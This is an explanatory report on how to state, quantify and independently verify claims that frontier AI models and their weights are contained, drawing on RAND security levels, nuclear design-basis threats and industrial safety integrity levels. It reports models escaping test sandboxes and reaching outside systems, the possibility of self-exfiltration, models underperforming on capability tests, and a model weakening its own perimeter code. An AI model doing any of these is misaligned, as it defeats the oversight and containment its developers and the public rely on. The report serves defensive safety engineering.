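# Performance targets and independent verification for AI containment

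## What containment means and what it takes to claim it

In AI safety and security, containment means the measures that stop anyone from taking a model's weights and keep a running model inside its permitted environment. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The permitted environment is whatever the developer lets the model reach while it runs, such as a set of files, some tools and a stored copy of part of the web.

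Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and test their most capable models on large clusters of computers, where the models write and run code. Some of these models are good at breaking into computer systems. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems; Blasting News' *Frontier AI* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A developer's claim that its models are contained therefore matters to people outside the company, most of whom cannot check it.

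### Two senses of one word

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, uses "containment" to mean protecting a model's weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) defines containment measures as information security controls against "model theft or self-exfiltration". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The controls are meant to protect the weights whether the thief is a foreign intelligence service, an employee or the model itself.

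OpenAI applies the term "containment" to the running model. Its guidelines of 29 September 2026 on reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that containment includes the sandboxes in which the company tests models and the research infrastructure around them.

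The two senses of containment overlap when a model copies its own weights out. Otherwise, one can fail without the other. A model can attack an outside computer over the network while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and a dishonest employee can steal the weights of a model that has never left its sandbox. The difference matters most after something has gone wrong, because the developer can switch off a model running on its own machines but can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. Fast shutdown can therefore partly make up for a weak sandbox, but there is no comparable remedy for weak protection of the weights.

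Security standards also differ in what they cover. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. The chief executive of the software vendor Coder points out in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that these levels grade protection against theft but do not assess whether a sandbox holds while a model works inside it. Three US agencies address both problems in ten voluntary practices dated 16 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to restrict what each AI agent can reach and to watch especially closely any channel through which someone could copy weights.

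### Barriers in a training cluster

A barrier is one layer of containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three kinds of barrier for the company's research systems: sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

A sandbox limits a program to the resources that someone has explicitly allowed. Linux, for instance, can give a program its own view of the running processes, the network and the file system, so that it can't see the rest of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Each component gets a restricted set of files, limited network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them. According to the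 paper, the sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. Its example is IronClaw, an agent system that runs tools inside a restricted runtime when the agent calls them directly, but not when the call goes through a separate connector known as an MCP server. The claim that IronClaw sandboxes its tools would therefore be true only of the direct calls.

Programs in an ordinary sandbox usually share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine gives the sandbox its own kernel, so the same flaw no longer gives a program direct access to the host. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this separation for AI coding agents but ranks it below controls on outgoing network traffic, which it treats as mandatory. That ranking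 fits the threat NVIDIA considers, an attacker who hides instructions in text the agent reads. In a training cluster, the model's own hacking skill is part of the threat, so the separate kernel is harder to treat as optional.

A network perimeter controls what enters and leaves the cluster. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks every destination the operator has not named, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. OpenAI has gone further and ended live internet access during frontier training. Its models now use a large store of indexed and cached web pages, as *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes.

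This still falls short of an air gap, the physical separation of a data centre from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that an air gap would require research teams to work on site at data centres around the world, and he doubts the extra security would be worth it. Without an air gap, the perimeter depends on rules that people write and can get wrong. The page store is also a service that the model touches, so OpenAI's September guidelines list it among the things to red-team, meaning to attack with permission as a test.

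Monitoring shortens the time between a breach and the response to it, but does not stop anything by itself. OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word fragment) and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and available reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports two time limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it then expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the model could continue the activity for an hour after the concern surfaces, in addition to any time before then.

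### Why "isolated" cannot be checked

A checkable containment claim has to name its boundary, the line that the model or its weights must not cross. A developer who states only that "the model runs in an isolated environment" has not specified what the model is isolated from. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its research systems with several separate aims: to reach the live internet, to escape security boundaries, or to contact agents that the system should keep separate from them. An environment can prevent one of these and fail to prevent another. The US agencies ask operators to define the intended boundaries for each agent and to place canaries (tripwires that reveal when an agent has access it should not have).

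The word also doesn't show how strong the isolation is. Coder's chief executive describes a taxonomy of agent sandboxes, published in March 2026 and still under community review, that grades the strength of each of seven defence layers from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the program inside can ignore the restriction. At grade 2, it cannot, but an operator could remove the restriction by changing the configuration. At grade 3, the kernel enforces the restriction, and nobody can reverse it once it applies. A developer could call any of these "isolated". The grades are more informative than the word alone, but they describe a mechanism and don't give a failure rate, and even a restriction enforced by the kernel can have a flaw.

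The worst defect of a claim such as "a properly configured sandbox contains the model" is that no event would show it to be false. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Coder's chief executive argued that the sandbox had been the problem and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. OpenAI drew a broader lesson, that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Without a standard set beforehand for what the sandbox had to withstand, the escape is compatible with both views. If every sandbox that fails is then found to have been badly configured, the claim can never be wrong, and it is of no use to a regulator. The remedy is to define in advance which events count as a breach, whatever the explanation for them.

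OpenAI's more recent wording names a boundary. The company says that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". But "arbitrary" is open to argument, since a model that gets a single query through to a single outside site may or may not have crossed the boundary. And no finite number of tests can establish that OpenAI will always be able to prevent such access.

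Loose wording also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and it is even less clear when a developer promises "appropriate" isolation.

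### From a statement to a claim

A performance target is a measurable level that containment must reach, such as a probability of failure or a response time. OpenAI has published one for stopping its research models. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI staff had an alert about a run within fifteen minutes but needed two and a half hours to end it. The company has since introduced Control Room, a central service that must give permission before the software running a model produces output. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the target is at most 35 seconds from when Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job until further progress is impossible.

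That figure has a starting event, an end event and a limit, so a tester with access could check the claim by timing several hundred stop instructions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts only when the instruction arrives, so the 35 seconds exclude the time that people or monitors need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

Verification means using tests, analysis of the design or mathematical proof to find out whether containment meets its target. In an audit, an independent assessor examines a containment claim and its evidence. The assessor can be a person or body, but must not answer to those who made the claim. Assessors need access to material that developers have good reason to keep secret, because publishing a full description of the defences would also help attackers.

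A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist that the argument must concern an outcome. Proof that the developer followed a design standard or used the latest testing methods does not by itself show that the system is safe enough. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic adds that they should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

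Developers do not yet use "safety case" in that strong a sense. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It now requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents, according to CIOL. A document called a safety case may therefore be much less rigorous than a nuclear engineer would expect.

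### Three questions about a containment claim

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their scheme works by if-then pairs. A capability threshold is a measured level of model ability or risk that triggers stronger containment, and a control threshold is the level of protection that the developer must then have in place. (Risk managers call the two measures key risk indicators and key control indicators.) A developer might commit itself, for example, to protect the weights against state-backed thieves once a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided. On containment the criteria come down to three questions:

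1. Has the developer defined its measures precisely for every threshold?
2. Has it proved that those measures are enough to meet the threshold?
3. Has an outside party verified that they are?

A precise definition counts for 60% of the score and proof for 40%. If the score for outside verification is higher than the weighted average of these two, it replaces that average. The rationale is that an audit of actual practice can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are loose. This is sensible for details that a company must keep confidential. But an assessor cannot verify that measures meet a threshold nobody has written down, so the definition has to be in writing, even if only the assessor and the developer see it.

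SaferAI wrote these criteria for protecting weights, and its researchers applied them only to published documents, recording whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. The questions apply just as well to a running model. Control Room does well on definition but has less proof. CIOL finds no independent benchmark results for Control Room's performance under different operating conditions, and Clubic reports that no independent body has published a verification of it.

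One strength of the design is that if Control Room breaks down, OpenAI's systems refuse all requests to the research models it covers until the service returns. But the 35-second figure applies only to model-running software that requests permission from Control Room. OpenAI continually runs agents and scripts to search its infrastructure for software that someone has started without this check. An assessor would want to know how reliably that search finds such software, which the published figure does not cover.

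The discussion below covers the three questions in order, from first wording a claim to retesting it after the model or its attackers change.

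## Writing a claim that can be tested

A containment claim is testable if a stranger with enough access could tell from its wording what to try, and which result would show the claim to be false. That takes five parts:

1. what the containment protects
2. where the boundary runs
3. which threat the containment must withstand
4. the exposure, meaning the period, the number of runs and the operating conditions
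5. which events count as a breach

By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company manages severe risks, states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." (Egress is outgoing traffic.) The published sentence gives part of the boundary and little else, though OpenAI may have a more exact version internally.

It's unclear what the sandbox is meant to protect. OpenAI lists it among measures against insiders, next to staff screening, in a chapter on guarding assets such as model weights. But a sandbox also protects other people's computers from the model, and the two aims need separate claims. The example here concerns the second aim. An imaginary developer trains a model, M, on cluster A and wants to claim that M cannot reach machines outside the cluster.

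"Restricted" implies that some traffic gets through, and "by default" implies that someone can grant exceptions, so the boundary must list the permitted connections. Suppose cluster A has two, one to a store of cached web pages and one to a local copy of public software packages. M may send both services requests in a fixed format, but it may not run code on their machines or make them fetch anything new from the internet.

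Exposure matters because small risks add up. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 0.01% over a hundred runs and about 63% over a million. Operating conditions matter too, because people tend to relax isolation when something breaks, and a claim limited to normal operation doesn't cover those periods. At its highest security level, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) would bar staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault.

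The developer has to choose which event in a chain counts as the breach. Harm to an outside company is what people care about, but it comes late and the parties may dispute it for months. A single data packet reaches an unlisted address earlier, and a device at the perimeter can record its arrival, provided that M cannot alter the record. If M escapes its sandbox but the perimeter stops its traffic, the developer should log the sandbox failure but not count it as a breach of this boundary.

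### Fixing the attacker in advance

The threat is harder to write down. In nuclear security, US regulations have included a design-basis threat since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines this as a general description of the attackers that a site's physical protection must withstand.

The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes nearly the same attackers for sabotage that would release radiation and for theft of the most sensitive nuclear material. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to hit. They have automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. An insider may help them passively, by passing on information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the attack. They may come as one group through one entrance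 or as several groups through different entrances. The rule also includes an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) explains in its final rule that operators then use the threat as the basis for defensive strategies specific to each site. Because the attacker is the same at every site, the regulator can compare sites and stage exercises in which a mock force plays that attacker.

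Specifying the attacker in advance also helps to settle who is responsible for a failure. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revised rule covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. If a ground team that fits the rule's description gets through, the operator's defence has failed. An operator breached from the air may have met the rule in full, and the question is then whether the regulator chose the right threat. People arguing over OpenAI's July 2026 breakout had no such description to refer to.

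The attacker that designers choose to defend against determines how much work they have to do. In a book chapter on computer security, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that designers who expect only hackers or common criminals can ignore large classes of vulnerabilities, because such attackers look for the easiest way in. Designers can therefore reduce their work by naming a weak attacker. That can be a reasonable choice, but readers of the claim should be able to see which attacker the designers chose.

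In June 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to take this logic further. An operator that opts into the new scheme would identify its "achievable target sets", which are the sets of equipment that the design-basis attacker could disable to cause an irreversible, large radioactive release before staff could prevent it. An operator that could show it had none, without counting on guards or any other active response, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. An AI developer could do a similar analysis by listing the combinations of barriers that the named attacker could defeat before anyone could stop it.

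A design-basis threat does not determine how reliable the defence must be. The current rules require "high assurance" without giving a number. The proposal would replace this with "reasonable assurance", because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms are functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. It would also redefine a breach as a later event in the chain, a radioactive release above set dose limits, instead of significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the plan as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken their protection. The regulator answers that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Even if that is right, an operator could make a weaker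 claim without changing its physical defences, so AI developers should have to publish any change to their definition of a breach.

### RAND's levels and the EU's security goal

RAND has written something close to a set of design-basis threats for the theft of a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one class.

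| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Approximate size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
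| SL4 | Leading state groups, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

Several developers now state their security targets using RAND's security levels. The levels define the threat well but leave the rest of the claim unspecified. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard state operations, but RAND puts no number on "likely" or "most". The wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve for the time being.

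Exposure, the number of operations a developer faces, is also missing. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though not all against AI developers. If each operation independently had a 5% chance of success, a developer that faced ten of them would have about a 40% chance of losing its weights.

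"We are at SL3" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the system stops crime syndicates and insiders, or that the developer has installed the measures on RAND's list for that level. The lists are long and concrete, and call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard, and its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer should therefore claim that its system stops a particular class of attacker, and cite the completed list as one piece of evidence.

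RAND has since extended the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five attacker classes unchanged, renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), and adds ISL1 to ISL5 for the techniques and know-how behind a model. A company could reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its techniques at ISL2, so "level 4" alone no longer identifies what the company protects. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a separate standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They argue that AI data centres need their own security standards that can be updated.

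The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes a looser approach. It requires developers who sign it to set a "security goal" that states which threat actors their security measures should protect the model against. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The attackers that every goal must cover are close to RAND's class for SL3. Developers have to include foreign states only if they expect them to attack.

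The main difference from nuclear practice is that under the EU code the developer writes its own security goal, whereas the US nuclear regulator chooses the design-basis threat that the operator has to meet. An independent assessor under the EU code therefore has to judge both whether the security meets the goal and whether the goal is high enough.

### When the attacker is the model

RAND's classes are of little help for model M on cluster A because they describe human operations to steal weights. M has no budget and is already inside the cluster. Many copies of it may run at once, and it is at the boundary in every run, whereas a nuclear plant may never face an armed assault.

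The headings of the nuclear rule still carry over quite well. Training and knowledge become M's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Equipment becomes the tools, files and computing time that the developer gives M. An attack by several groups becomes an attack by several coordinated copies of M. Inside assistance becomes help from another model, or from a service that holds passwords M lacks.

The assumption that the attacker stays the same between reviews doesn't carry over, because training changes M's skill, sometimes within a single run. So the claim has to include a capability limit, the level of skill up to which the developer says the containment holds, and M's measured skill has to stay below that limit by some margin.

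The tiers in OpenAI's framework could serve as a scale for the limit. In its second tier for cyber offence, a model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. In the third, it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A developer could claim that its containment holds for any model below the third tier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a rule from the EU code that tiers must be measurable and must include at least one the model has not yet reached, so there is always a higher tier to name. But two models in the second tier could differ greatly in skill, and the tier alone would not show how close either was to the limit.

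A finer scale makes it possible to calculate the margin. Suppose the developer has a set of break-in exercises, each rated by the hours a skilled person needs, and scores a model by the longest exercise it reliably completes. Let *m* be the model's score and *L* the limit. Let *e* be a factor for ability that the test missed, and *g* a factor for improvement before the next test. The claim applies only as long as

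*m* × *e* × *g* ≤ *L*.

With invented figures, if M scores 8 hours, *e* is 2 and *g* is 1.5, the product is 24 hours, which is within a limit of 40 hours. If a later version scores 16 hours and *e* and *g* stay the same, the product is 48 hours and the claim no longer holds, even though the score itself is less than half the limit.

The factor *e* is needed because tests tend to underestimate capability. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound, since better prompting and tools may bring out more, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The factor *g* depends on how often the developer tests. For its most capable models under the EU rules, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its safety report, and it runs lighter tests in between when a model changes. A developer that relied only on the six-monthly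 review would need a *g* that covers six months of progress.

The weak point is *e*. Even OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control includes models that may subtly underperform on a test when instructed to. If a model might do this unprompted, the developer can't tell from its scores how much ability it is hiding, and has to estimate *e* by other means or assume a large value. Hours are also a rough unit, because a model that is mediocre at most exercises could be excellent at the one kind of flaw that cluster A has.

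### The rewritten claim

With these parts in place, the imaginary developer can replace "M runs in an isolated environment" with the following. The figures are again invented.

> **Protects:** all computers outside cluster A, including those that host the page store and the package copy.<br>
> **Boundary:** M may send requests in the published format to the two services. No other data from M leaves cluster A, and M runs no code on the services' machines.<br>
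> **Threat:** up to 1,000 cooperating copies of M, with the tools on the attached list, and an outsider who can place text on public web pages that the store may copy. The claim lapses if *m* × *e* × *g* exceeds 40 hours.<br>
> **Exposure:** up to 200,000 training runs between 1 January and 30 June 2027, including software updates, debugging and emergency repairs.<br>
> **Breach:** the perimeter recorder logs traffic from M to an unlisted address, a service carries out a request outside the format, or code from M runs on a service's machine. A breach counts whatever its cause and whether or not it harms anyone.<br>
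> **Target:** the probability of at least one breach during this exposure is below *p*.

The last line sets a probability, *p*, instead of promising that a breach will never happen. Choosing *p* is a separate problem, but the lines above it define what *p* is the probability of. If M reaches the internet because an engineer mistyped a firewall rule during a repair, that counts as a breach too.

This claim does not cover theft of M's weights by a foreign state. The developer would write a separate claim for that, using one of RAND's attacker classes as the threat and defining a breach as an unauthorised party having a copy of the weights.

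### Common errors

Even a claim with all five parts can describe the wrong system. A common mistake is to analyse the sandbox but forget the services it shares with the rest of the company, such as login, logging, job scheduling, storage and backups. RAND points out that an otherwise comprehensive defence fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists somewhere else, and that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap against another. Similarly, an otherwise secure sandbox fails if the model running in it can reach a poorly defended logging server. The analyst should start from the model, list everything it can send data to, then list everything those systems can reach.

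The lower layers of the system need the same treatment. The National Academies describe "tunneling" attacks, which exploit a weakness at a level below the one at which the developer designed or tested the system. In their example, an attacker alters the built-in code of the processor that runs an encryption scheme instead of attacking the scheme itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also notes that testing safeguards together can reveal vulnerabilities even when each component works correctly in isolation.

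Another mistake is to leave out the systems of outside testing firms. A developer may hire a firm to measure how well M can hack, and M may be allowed to act on the firm's network. Even if M's weights stay on the developer's servers, the boundary that matters is then the one at the firm, which the claim about cluster A does not cover. If the firm runs its own copy of M, the weights are exposed there too. RAND counts a separate organisation running the model as one of five environments that need protection, alongside training, research, internal use and public access. From SL3 upwards, it asks for suppliers' security to match the developer's own. The developer can either extend the boundary to the firm's systems or write a second claim for them. In both cases, the firm has to accept the same definition of a breach and agree to report any that occur.

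The last common error is to define the threat once and not update it as models improve. The capability limit deals with this for the model inside the cluster, but human attackers also improve because they use AI. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents (2026)* cites a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets. The case shows software replacing much of the skilled labour by which RAND measures its classes, though it doesn't show that amateurs can now do the same, because the attackers were probably working for the Chinese state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's levels, expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable.

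RAND's scheme puts an operation in the SL3 class if it is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with a million dollars, so one person whose AI agents can match them belongs there too. A developer's claim to stop that class can therefore remain true even after its reason for choosing the class, that only states could do more, becomes false. The lists of measures can also go out of date, because RAND based them on what each class could do in 2024 and expected some of those abilities to change substantially.

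The US regulator deals with the same problem by regularly reviewing its design-basis threat and revising it when the danger changes. AI developers would have to do this more often. The simplest safeguard is to put an expiry date in the claim, and to review the claim sooner if attackers gain access to a markedly more capable model.

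## Setting the number for the whole system and for each barrier

The claim about cluster A ended with a probability, *p*, that the imaginary developer has yet to choose. To choose it, the developer has to start from the harm a breach could cause and decide how often such harm is tolerable.

### From tolerable harm to a control threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives three steps for deciding how much protection is needed against a harm. The first is to set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability and a severity per year. If severity can't be quantified, a scenario can replace it, such as a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Second, the developer picks a capability threshold. Third, it works out which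 control threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance once a model reaches that capability threshold.

The paper gives one complete example, which it labels as fictional, linking a model's capability to a security requirement and a risk limit. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain RAND's security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

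Any two of the three quantities determine the third. A simple formula, which is not in the paper, makes this concrete. Let *T* be the number of serious harms per year that society tolerates from the system, *d* the number of serious attempts per year, and *c* the chance that a breach leads to serious harm. The failure probability per attempt can then be at most

*T* / (*d* × *c*).

Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious harm in 1,000 years, cluster A faces 20 serious attempts a year, and one breach in ten leads to serious harm (all invented figures). The cluster may then have at most one breach in 100 years, so the probability of failure per attempt must not exceed 0.001 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.0005. If a later version of M is so skilled that half of all breaches would lead to serious harm, the limit falls to 0.0001, even though the cluster is unchanged.

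A developer can also start with the containment it has and use the formula to work out which models it can run. If its best containment fails once in 500 attempts and there are 20 attempts a year, it can only run models for which at most one breach in 40 would do serious harm. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual approach in practice, because few measures exist against the gravest risks and developers can vary capability more easily. They want a developer that can't reach the control threshold to stop development until it can.

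All of this requires a value for *T*, the risk tolerance. In aviation, the regulator sets it. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues want regulators to do the same for AI and developers to set and document their own tolerance in the meantime. A developer that sets none still accepts some risk when it chooses its protections, but outsiders can't tell how much. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

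Campos and colleagues also treat the tolerance as a budget for the developer to divide among risks. Failures to contain M can use only part of it, because misuse by customers and theft of the weights count against the same budget. Society's tolerance also has to cover several developers. Five developers that each had one breach in 100 years would together have one about every 20 years.

### What a safety integrity level measures

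Safety engineers have long turned tolerable accident rates into targets for protective equipment. Many follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that electronics and software perform, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least dependable, to SIL 4.

Each level has one definition for protection that is rarely needed and another for protection in continuous use. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) reprints the values from IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

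| Level | Rare use: average failure probability per demand | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

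A demand is what this report calls an attempt. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines a function as being in "low demand mode" if it faces no more than one demand a year, and in "high demand mode" if it faces more.

According to Lundteigen and Rausand in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, there are two measures because the effect of a hidden fault depends on whether a system is needed occasionally or continuously. An emergency shutdown system can sit broken for months without harm if nothing goes wrong in that time, so it is measured by the chance that it is broken when someone needs it. Railway signals work all the time, so a dangerous fault can cause an accident straight away, and they are measured by how often they fail.

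The imaginary developer's target falls in a different SIL depending on the measure used. A failure probability of 0.0005 per attempt is in SIL 3. At twenty attempts a year, that equals one breach in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in SIL 1. Twenty attempts a year count as high demand, for which IEC 61508 uses the hourly rate, while IEC 61511 allows either measure and gives no guidance on which to choose. Analog Devices' *hazardous event rate* notes that the two scales agree only at about one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. A developer that advertised "SIL 3 containment" would therefore have to state which measure it used and how many attempts it expected.

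For M, the measure per attempt is usually more practical, because a red team can make attempts and count how often containment fails, whereas nobody can observe a cluster for 100 years. But the developer then has to estimate *d*, and a version of M that tried 200 times a year instead of 20 would need containment ten times as reliable. The developer also has to count the same kind of attempt throughout. If it sets the target for 20 serious attempts but tests containment with thousands of clumsy probes, containment will appear to meet the target easily.

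Multiplying the number of attempts by the failure probability also requires independence. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces guidance from the standard's publisher, warns that the result holds only if the equipment that causes the demands is adequately independent of the protection. In a chemical plant, the fault that raises the pressure must not also disable the relief valve. In an AI company, M might write or review the code that configures its own perimeter. M would then make the attempts and could also weaken the barrier, so the developer could no longer treat the number of attempts and the failure probability as independent.

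The probability of failure per demand is an average because hidden faults build up between tests. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee calculate an example for a valve that releases gas to a flare, with a mechanical device as backup and a tolerable accident rate of one in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the valve system may fail on at most one demand in 200, and about four tests a year are enough. At 20 demands a year, the limit is one in 2,000, which requires about 36 tests a year. If the tolerable accident rate were ten times lower, the system would need testing almost daily, which the engineers consider unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment.

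Containment has the advantage that a sandbox doesn't wear out, so the developer can test it every day. A daily test will find a firewall rule that someone changed by mistake the day before, but it won't find a flaw it was never designed to trigger.

The SIL figures themselves apply only partly to AI containment. According to Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, they are targets for random hardware failures, such as a sensor that burns out. A sandbox mostly fails because of mistakes in code or configuration, which are there from the start and let the same attack succeed every time. Even for industrial equipment, ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* describes the proof that a function meets its level as "far more than a quantitative exercise", because engineers must also examine the system's architecture and its protection against design faults. A developer can use IEC 61508's method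 of deriving a target, but won't have the confidence that comes from decades of data on valves and sensors.

### Dividing the target between two barriers

Suppose M has to defeat both a sandbox and a network perimeter to cause a breach. With the same invented figures, the two barriers together may fail on at most 0.0005 of attempts.

If the barriers are fully independent and each fails with probability *p* per attempt (a different *p* from the one in the claim), both fail with probability *p*². Setting *p*² = 0.0005 gives *p* ≈ 0.022. Each barrier could then fail about once in 45 attempts, a target that sounds easy to meet.

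Real barriers share weaknesses, so one fault can defeat several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and an example is a stolen administrator password that opens two barriers. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the most widely used way to calculate the effect of such failures, the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model assumes that a fixed share of each barrier's failures, called beta, comes from shared causes, and that each shared cause always defeats every barrier.

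If beta is 10%, each barrier fails on its own with probability 0.9*p*, and a shared cause defeats both with probability 0.1*p*. The combined probability is about

(0.9*p*)² + 0.1*p* = 0.81*p*² + 0.1*p*.

At *p* = 0.022 this comes to about 0.0026, five times the target, and the developer should expect a breach every 19 years instead of every 100. To meet the target of 0.0005, each barrier's failure probability has to fall to about 0.0048, or one failure in about 210 attempts. At that level, shared causes account for about 96% of the remaining risk.

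The next table shows how sensitive the result is to beta.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Highest failure probability allowed for each barrier | Average time between breaches if each barrier stays at 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.022 | 100 years |
| 5% | 0.0086 | 32 years |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 19 years |
| 20% | 0.0025 | 10 years |

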